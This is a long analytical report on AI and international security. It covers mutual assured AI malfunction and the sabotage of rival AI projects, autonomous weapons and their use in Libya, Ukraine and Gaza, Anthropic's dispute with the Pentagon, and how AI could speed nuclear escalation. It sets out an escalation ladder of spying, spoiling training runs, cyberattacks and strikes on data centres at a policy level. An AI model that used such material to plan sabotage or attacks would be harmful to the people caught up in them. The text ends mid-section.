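*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this prospect mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr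 Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

A state has reason to fear a rival's lead whether or not the rival can control what it builds. A rival in control of a superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including missile defences that made other countries' nuclear weapons useless. A rival that lost control would endanger everyone, including its own allies. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure other states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that Russia would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by the three who proposed MAIM, asks readers to imagine Beijing in the lead instead.

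The ways to stop a rival form a ladder of escalation that starts with spying. Next come covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a model, then open cyberattacks, and then physical attacks on data centres, the buildings full of chips where developers train and run AI systems. The last step is to attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, David Abecassis explains that such a ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

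### Description and recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will by default attack rivals' AI projects, because they already have the motive and the means. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, that most AI developers have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

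The recommendation is that states keep their AI projects vulnerable to attack and make their threats more orderly. They should tell each other which projects they would attack, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should also avoid defences that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and eventually let each other inspect their data centres.

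Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper blurs the prediction and the recommendation. A defender of the paper conceded, in a reply below their article, that the paper could have been clearer. A government could accept the prediction and still reject the advice. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might do so by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on what would provoke an attack.

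### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To delay or destroy an AI project |
| When it would act | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Whether it can wait and respond later | Yes, because some of its weapons would survive | Perhaps not, if the rival already has superintelligence |
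| How visible the trigger is | Others can see missiles coming | AI progress may look like ordinary computing |
| What crosses the line | Launching nuclear weapons | Fully automated AI research, which developers may approach in small steps |

The ability to respond later makes a large difference. Tan compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff in which a first strike costs *I*, retaliation does damage *D*, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

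(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, the prize must exceed 37.5 when π is 0.8, but 1,000 when π is 0.1. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make it safe for both sides to wait, but a state that waits while its rival builds superintelligence has no such protection.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He argues that nuclear peace lasted because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

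Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should judge MAIM against American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, not against nuclear retaliation. They argue that the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. They add that MAIM only has to last for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Their reply fairly answers the complaint that sabotage is hard to trace, but it leaves both sides with a reason to act early. The comparison with Iran is also limited because Iran could not answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

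### Can a state see what its rival is doing?

A state can threaten a dangerous project only if it can recognise one. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could do this reliably. Satellites and spies can find chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

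Arnold worries that the United States might miss a breakthrough in China, or that it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. More spying could reduce such mistakes, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too, so the rival may treat any spying as part of the race.

A simple game shows that the decision to attack depends heavily on good information. State A either races for superintelligence or holds back, and state B either strikes A's data centres or waits. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

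| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, −4 |
| **A races** | 10, −10 | −15, −4 |

If B can see what A is doing, B will strike when A races and wait when A holds back, because losing 4 from a strike is better than losing 10 from letting A race. A knows this and is deterred from racing, so nobody attacks.

If B can't see what A is doing, no fixed pair of choices is stable. A will race if it expects B to wait, which gives B a reason to strike. But if A expects a strike, it will hold back, and then B has no reason to strike. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with A racing 40% of the time and B striking 50% of the time. B therefore attacks a harmless project 30% of the time, and A races without interference 20% of the time. On average A loses 2.5 and B loses 4, whereas both would get 0 if B could see what A was doing. Critics who say that MAIM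 has no stable equilibrium are therefore right if states can't see what their rivals are doing, but not if they can see well enough.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards accepting them. Abecassis thinks this reasoning is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and needs a believable threat to get inspections. Spying might solve this problem. If security at AI companies is as poor as Hendrycks and Khoja say, a government may already know enough to make a rough threat and demand better access. Better security would protect models from thieves, but it would also make spying harder.

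Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a standing threat to attack makes a false alarm more harmful. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### Where would the line be?

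The main red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. They choose it because it is the most plausible way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one. The red line would still allow ordinary commercial AI, which a state would have no reason to attack.

Developers are likely to approach this line gradually. If AI systems do 60% of a company's research this year and 70% next year, neither step looks like an act of war, and a rival that tolerated the first will find it hard to justify bombing data centres over the second. Abecassis calls this problem "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney. Rendall and colleagues think this process may already be in its early stages, since AI agents now have a crucial role in building AI.

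Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no state has taken down the American power grid. The example is only partly convincing, because a power cut across half a country would be sudden and obvious, whereas a company can automate its research without outsiders knowing. The grid may also have survived for other reasons, such as the difficulty of the attack or a lack of motive.

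A separate problem, Abecassis warns, is that a recursion might produce superintelligence too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this would take months to years. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in large data centres, because outsiders can monitor these steps more easily. But that would also delay many uses of AI that threaten nobody, so states would have to give up more to agree to it.

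### Could sabotage stop a project?

Even a well-informed attacker might only slow its rival down. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. AI developers use different kinds of hardware in many places, and could switch off the power if they noticed an attack spreading. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

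Abecassis has also taken part in exercises in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. Such exercises are weak evidence, since the organisers have to decide in advance how well each kind of attack works.

Delay may be too small a punishment to deter a state that expects to rule the world if it succeeds. Suppose success is worth 100, and losing the project to sabotage is 10 worse than giving it up voluntarily. If sabotage stops the project with probability *q*, racing is worthwhile as long as 100(1 − *q*) is more than 10*q*, so sabotage must work at least 91% of the time to deter the state. Rehman and colleagues argue that the difference is close to zero, because a state that gives in also loses its programme. In that case only certain failure would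 deter it. If the attacker threatened wider damage and raised the difference to 100, a 50% chance of stopping the project would be enough, but such an attack would be much closer to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of improving it, and it might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would at least know its intentions. This claim is more modest, and easier to defend, than the claim that no state would dare to race.

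The opposing camp wants AI projects to be hard to attack. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, and having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, want to deter conflict through resilience and avoid disrupting American progress.

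The two camps differ mainly over how suddenly superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small, uneven steps, so that neither side reaches a point where it must attack or submit. If so, resilient data centres make an attack less tempting and do little harm. But if recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into dominance within months, the same defences would also protect a state seeking dominance. Rivals might attack before the defences were finished, because they would not get another chance.

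### Would leaders dare to attack a nuclear power?

The United States and China lead in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on an American data centre would probably be even more dangerous. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

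Rendall and colleagues have a more basic doubt about whether leaders would believe in the danger at all. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. In that case it is hard to imagine them going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like a harmless activity. Rendall and colleagues note that this complacency has an advantage, because it makes such a war less likely.

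They also give reasons to think that leaders might attack. States have gone to war because they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An attack would be more likely if it became obvious that the other side's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States and China could already fight over it.

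Whether an attack seems worthwhile depends heavily on what leaders believe. Suppose they think that a rival's project has a 40% chance of bringing it dominance and that an attack would halve this chance. Suppose also that they rate the harm to them from the rival's dominance at 100 and from nuclear war at 1,000. The attack then prevents 20 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. If they consider the rival's dominance as bad as nuclear war, this limit rises to 20 points. Leaders who think that superintelligence is science fiction would accept no added risk.

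A state needs much less conviction to spy on or sabotage a rival's AI project than to go to war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it even when little is at stake. So a government could quite easily begin to sabotage AI projects without deciding that superintelligence was worth a war. A state with a weak AI industry might be more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best systems.

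### Attacks and official policy in 2026

In 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran sent swarms of drones against American-owned data centres in the Gulf, though apparently not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September, more than six months later. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026) reported that in July Iran said it had hit Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles.

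Iran's motives seem to have been economic and military. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a strategy of responding to military force by inflicting economic damage, which also included attacks on refineries and tourist attractions. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) adds that the United States had made the data centres useful to its own armed forces.

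The attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable, because fairly cheap weapons put expensive buildings out of action for months. But Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions, and critics of MAIM expect this kind of dispersal to reduce the effect of an attack. The attacks are also poor evidence about whether a state would start a war over AI, because Iran was already at war and the buildings were not on American soil.

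Official policy offers even less support for the idea that MAIM already exists. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still described the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in American policy. The strategy it recommends would threaten sanctions and diplomatic consequences against states that steal American models or attack American AI infrastructure, so it would deter the sabotage on which MAIM relies rather than threaten it. Rendall and colleagues report that Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but that does not show he plans to bomb a rival's data centres. Mazarr finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

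## What are autonomous weapons, where are they used and how do they spread?

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Iran's long-range attack drones don't fit this definition when used in the normal way. Nobody steers them in flight, but a person has chosen the target and its coordinates are entered before launch.

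### Who selects and who attacks

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that the armed forces intend to use only against individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a missile is semi-autonomous if an officer sends it after a particular formation of tanks and leaves the rest to its guidance system, but autonomous if the officer sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

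The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition, which also doesn't require AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something such as heat, shape or radio signals, and it attacks when the readings match a general profile of a target. The ICRC (2026) stresses that the user therefore can't know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

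The ICRC counts a landmine as a crude autonomous weapon because the victim sets it off, but the American directive does not apply to mines. The American categories also depend more on how the owner intends to use a weapon than the ICRC's definition does. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, which can find targets and carry out a whole attack without human help. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. If the owner dropped that rule, the same drone would count as an autonomous weapon under the directive.

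Even a specific group of targets can become hard to define after launch. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation.

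Official statements have added to the confusion. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, says the phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that the directive's first version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version doesn't either, but it asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before entering service, though the deputy secretary can waive this in an emergency. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports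 that on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews of the text.

### Which stages machines perform

Machines can take over some stages of an attack while people keep the others. Public debate often confuses automatic defences, software that recommends targets, and weapons that choose targets themselves. The table also includes the guided drones that are now common in Ukraine.

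| Stage | Automatic defence | Software that recommends targets | Drone with terminal guidance | Weapon that chooses its targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where and when to operate | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Finding possible targets | Machine | Machine | Human, usually through a drone's camera | Machine |
| Selecting what to attack | Machine, usually under supervision | Human | Human | Machine |
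| Carrying out the attack | Machine | A separate weapon, on human orders | Machine, for the last stretch | Machine |

Automatic defences are autonomous weapons under both definitions, and navies have used them for decades. A ship's close-in gun tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires by itself, because the crew would have only seconds to react. These defences cause little controversy. The ICRC notes that, apart from mines, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. The American directive exempts many supervised defences from its review by senior officials.

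Software that recommends targets is not a weapon under either definition. It produces a list of people or buildings, and humans decide which to attack with ordinary aircraft or guns. How much this differs in practice from a weapon that selects its own targets depends on how carefully the humans check the list.

Weapons that choose their own targets are older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. An air-defence radar is fairly easy to identify because it sends out a distinctive signal, whereas it is much harder to tell a lorry carrying soldiers from one carrying civilian goods.

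### Libya, Ukraine and Gaza

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people concerns fighting in Libya in 2020, when the Tripoli government's forces pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had attacked convoys and retreating soldiers, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to their operators.

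The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya but weak evidence about how it operated there. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had ever chosen a target by itself. It identified no such strike and did not say that one had killed anyone. Its description would also fit a drone that kept following a target its operator had marked before losing contact. The manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. In July 2026 Just Security still wrote only of "potential use".

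Much better evidence comes from Ukraine, although most of it concerns drones whose pilots choose the target. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on a screen, and software on the drone tracks the vehicle's image and steers the drone over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such autonomy raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her figures are rough and do not come from controlled trials.

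If guidance raises a small attack drone's hit rate from roughly 15% to 75%, it pays for itself. Such a drone costs about $500 in Ukraine. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was paying the company Auterion almost $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, or about $1,500 each. A drone with a kit therefore costs about $2,000, but each hit would cost about $2,700, compared with $3,300 for unguided drones. Guidance would also save pilots' time, because a hit would take fewer than two flights on average instead of nearly seven.

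In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators selected the final groups of targets, while the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and use computer vision to rank the targets. Russia may have gone further with the V2U, an attack drone it began using in February 2025 that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. This account relies on Ukrainian intelligence, which can examine the wreckage but has an interest in how Russian weapons are perceived. A drone's equipment also doesn't prove whether the drone or an operator chose the target in a given attack.

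The evidence from Gaza concerns targeting software. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that early in the war officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders can't settle the matter without access to the records.

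If the officers' account is accurate, human approval did little to limit the system's errors. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift. With a 10% error rate across the whole list, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the American military also used AI in the 2026 Iran war and said that humans made the final decisions. Just Security describes the war as a case in which AI automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon fires.

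### Why they spread more easily than nuclear weapons

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) draws on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison to explain how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. AI is also digital, so small laboratories can advance it without the large physical plants that nuclear weapons need. And it changes so quickly that an agreement may be out of date before diplomats finish it.

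An armed drone needs motors, a camera, a radio and a small computer, all of which are easy to buy and have civilian uses. Ukrainian intelligence reported that the V2U's computer used a Jetson Orin, a module that Nvidia sells for robots and other machines. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are hard to hide. Export controls can slow the supply of drone parts, but not nearly as well as they can slow the supply of plutonium.

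The software spreads even more easily. Copying a program that recognises tanks costs almost nothing, whereas each new nuclear bomb takes about as much uranium as the first. A thief or a disloyal employee could pass on a copy while the owner keeps the original. An army that captures an enemy drone may also be able to learn from its software.

Governments have helped the weapons to spread by selling them, as Israel did when it sold the Harpy to China in the 1990s. Governments also copy each other's plans. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance that followed two months later. Rivals that see such a command being set up have a reason to build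 their own.

### How jamming removes the human link

A pilot needs a radio link, and an enemy can jam it. Suppose a piloted drone hits its target 60% of the time if the link holds and never if it fails. An autonomous drone is worse at recognising targets and hits only 40% of the time, but jamming doesn't affect it. If jamming breaks a share *j* of the links, the piloted drone succeeds with probability

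0.6 × (1 − *j*).

The autonomous drone is better when *j* is more than one third. When jamming breaks 80% of the links, the piloted drone hits only 12% of the time.

Jamming creates a security dilemma. It is purely defensive, but it makes the other side's piloted drones useless and so gives that side a reason to use autonomous ones. If both armies jam, both have a reason to switch, even if each would rather keep its pilots. The switch may also kill civilians whose deaths neither army takes into account. For example, if 2% of piloted attacks and 10% of autonomous ones hit civilian vehicles by mistake, an army that cares only about hitting enemy targets will ignore the difference.

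Terminal guidance overcomes jamming only if the pilot can see the target before the signal fails. This works when the jammer covers only the last few hundred metres before the target. If jamming covers 20 kilometres, the drone loses contact long before a target comes into view. The army must then either give it fixed coordinates, which are little use against moving vehicles, or let it find and choose a target itself, which would make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous.

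Russia and Ukraine also defeat jamming with drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. But the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. Fibre also doesn't reduce the shortage of pilots or the delay while a human decides. That delay matters most when the enemy's weapons are also automated, which is when mistakes could escalate fastest.

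### Access by armed groups

Armed groups began using small drones long before they could make them autonomous. In the battle of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones that anyone could buy. Autonomy would let attackers strike places that jammers protect, leave before the attack, and launch more drones than they could fly themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that small autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because the number of attackers would no longer limit the number of victims.

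For now, most groups have simpler options. A piloted drone or a car bomb is enough against an undefended target, and a failed autonomous attack wastes explosives, which are often harder to get than electronics. A group also needs pictures of its targets and somewhere to test its software. A state sponsor could supply all of this, so finished weapons from a government are probably a more immediate danger than weapons that terrorists build from scratch.

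### Would autonomous weapons make war more humane?

Supporters argue that a more accurate weapon needs less explosive and leaves fewer stray shells. It can also replace a soldier in a dangerous place. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop, but a robot could wait to see who gets out, because an army can accept losing it. Automatic defences already save lives by shooting down missiles. If guided drones replace artillery barrages near a town, its residents may be safer.

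The main argument on the other side is that these weapons can misidentify targets, and the share of attacks that are mistakes depends heavily on where the weapon operates. Suppose software recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. In a desert with 20 of each, it would pick out 19 military vehicles and, on average, 0.4 civilian ones. In a city with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, it would pick out 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so more than half of its attacks would be mistakes.

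Such errors are more likely in war than in tests. The ICRC points to hacking, enemy deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems. Telling soldiers from civilians is especially hard, and the law also protects soldiers who surrender or are badly wounded, even though they are often still in uniform.

Human approval does not always prevent mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both of its crew. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, trusted the classification. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore want humans to have enough time and information to judge whether the machine is right, not just the power to approve an attack.

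When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. A war crime usually requires intent or recklessness, but the commander did not choose the victims and the programmer never saw the battlefield. The ICRC insists that the people who plan and launch an attack remain answerable for it, because only humans can judge whether it is lawful. To convict a commander, though, a prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander should have foreseen. Governments also disagree about how much control a commander must have. According to The Cove, NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control".

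Machines could make some investigations easier because they can record sensor data. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require armed forces to keep data on how weapons select targets and to let operators stop an attack. The Senate committee that approved the bill in June also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

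Putting fewer soldiers at risk may also make wars more likely. In the earlier example of two states bargaining, A expected to lose 0.10 from a war and B 0.15, so both preferred any deal giving A between 0.50 and 0.75 to fighting. If drones cut A's losses to 0.02, A will accept no less than 0.58, and the range of peaceful deals shrinks from 0.25 to 0.17. A deal is still possible, but a bluff or misjudgement is more likely to lead to war. Drones can also make war less likely, because cheap ones let a weaker state inflict heavy losses on an invader.

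The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons is strongest when they attack missiles, radars or warships far from civilians, and weakest when they attack people in towns. Armies have mostly used the first kind, but the ICRC warns that they are starting to use autonomous weapons against more types of targets and in more situations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the November treaty talks that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

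### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over these uses reached the American courts. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let its Claude models run fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans.

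Anthropic said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough, and it offered to work with the department to improve its reliability. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, called Dario Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the armed forces personally.

The government then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets it exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the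 record the government submitted to justify this "slim".

The department argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that an army can't plan properly if a company whose AI it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. The worry is reasonable, but it is more obviously a reason to choose another supplier than to stop contractors from using Claude in their civilian work.

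The practical effect of Anthropic's condition on weapons is uncertain. If humans approve all critical decisions, as the department says, the condition would have changed little in 2026. It would have mattered if the department later relaxed its own policy. It covered only Anthropic's models, so a rival that accepted the department's terms could replace the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough reason to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. According to Civil Rights Litigation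 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the full appeals court, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the government.

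## Can automated systems start or widen a war?

Most of the AI that armed forces use doesn't fire weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, while AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat". Such systems could still make war more likely by changing what leaders have to fear in a crisis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that escalation does not require an AI system that decides to start a war.

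Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side gains by striking first. Suppose two nuclear-armed states both want peace. A state that strikes first will suffer 60 units of damage from the other side's surviving weapons. If it waits, it will suffer 100 if the other side attacks and none otherwise. Striking first is better only if the state puts the chance of an attack above 60%. If a first strike could destroy enough of the enemy's weapons to reduce the damage from retaliation to 20, the threshold would fall to 20%. Each state also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives it more reason to expect an attack.

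SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is inadvertent if a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental if it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. AI could contribute to all three.

### Less time to decide

AI can help armies find targets, plan attacks and coordinate weapons faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz writes that leaders may therefore fear losing a conventional war, or dying in an attack, before they can make a reasoned decision. To be sure of responding, they may adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. Or they may authorise lower-ranking commanders to launch. Both arrangements make a false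 alarm more dangerous.

Suppose officers can check an alarm once every five minutes, and each check exposes a false alarm 80% of the time. If the checks are independent, officers with 15 minutes to decide will miss 0.8% of false alarms, while officers with five minutes will miss 20%.

Haste also makes people rely more on advice. SIPRI warns that software that recommends an action without showing its reasons can bias a commander towards acting. Rendall and colleagues fear that governments with too little time might eventually leave launch decisions to AI. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI system programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. That crisis lasted 13 days, long enough for President Kennedy to reject the air strike that many of his advisers at first favoured.

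### Threats to retaliatory forces

Some states hide nuclear missiles in submarines or move them around on lorries so that enough would survive an attack. Horowitz describes how AI might expose them. Drones could watch the lorries continuously, and sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. Software could then combine the data fast enough to guide an attack. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accurate conventional weapons might be enough for such an attack, so the attacker would not have to use nuclear weapons first.

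Fear of such an attack could be dangerous even if nobody planned one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that as preventive strikes become more feasible, every nuclear power must assume its own weapons are at greater risk. It will then keep them closer to launch and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously.

Hacking could have a similar effect. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites war games in which some groups of officers, officials and academics could hack the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

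Disarming a nuclear power would still be extremely hard. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that the attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning and destroy all the submarines and mobile launchers at nearly the same time. If there are 50 of these and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, it will destroy all 50 only 8% of the time. At 99% each, it will succeed 61% of the time. Small improvements in tracking could therefore matter a great deal, but only if the chance of destroying each target is already close to 100%.

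Horowitz doubts that AI alone could bring an attacker that close. A launcher can drive away while its coordinates are being sent to a missile, and monitoring whole oceans would require better batteries and underwater communications. For now, leaders' beliefs about tracking are probably more dangerous than tracking itself.

### Automated responses that set each other off

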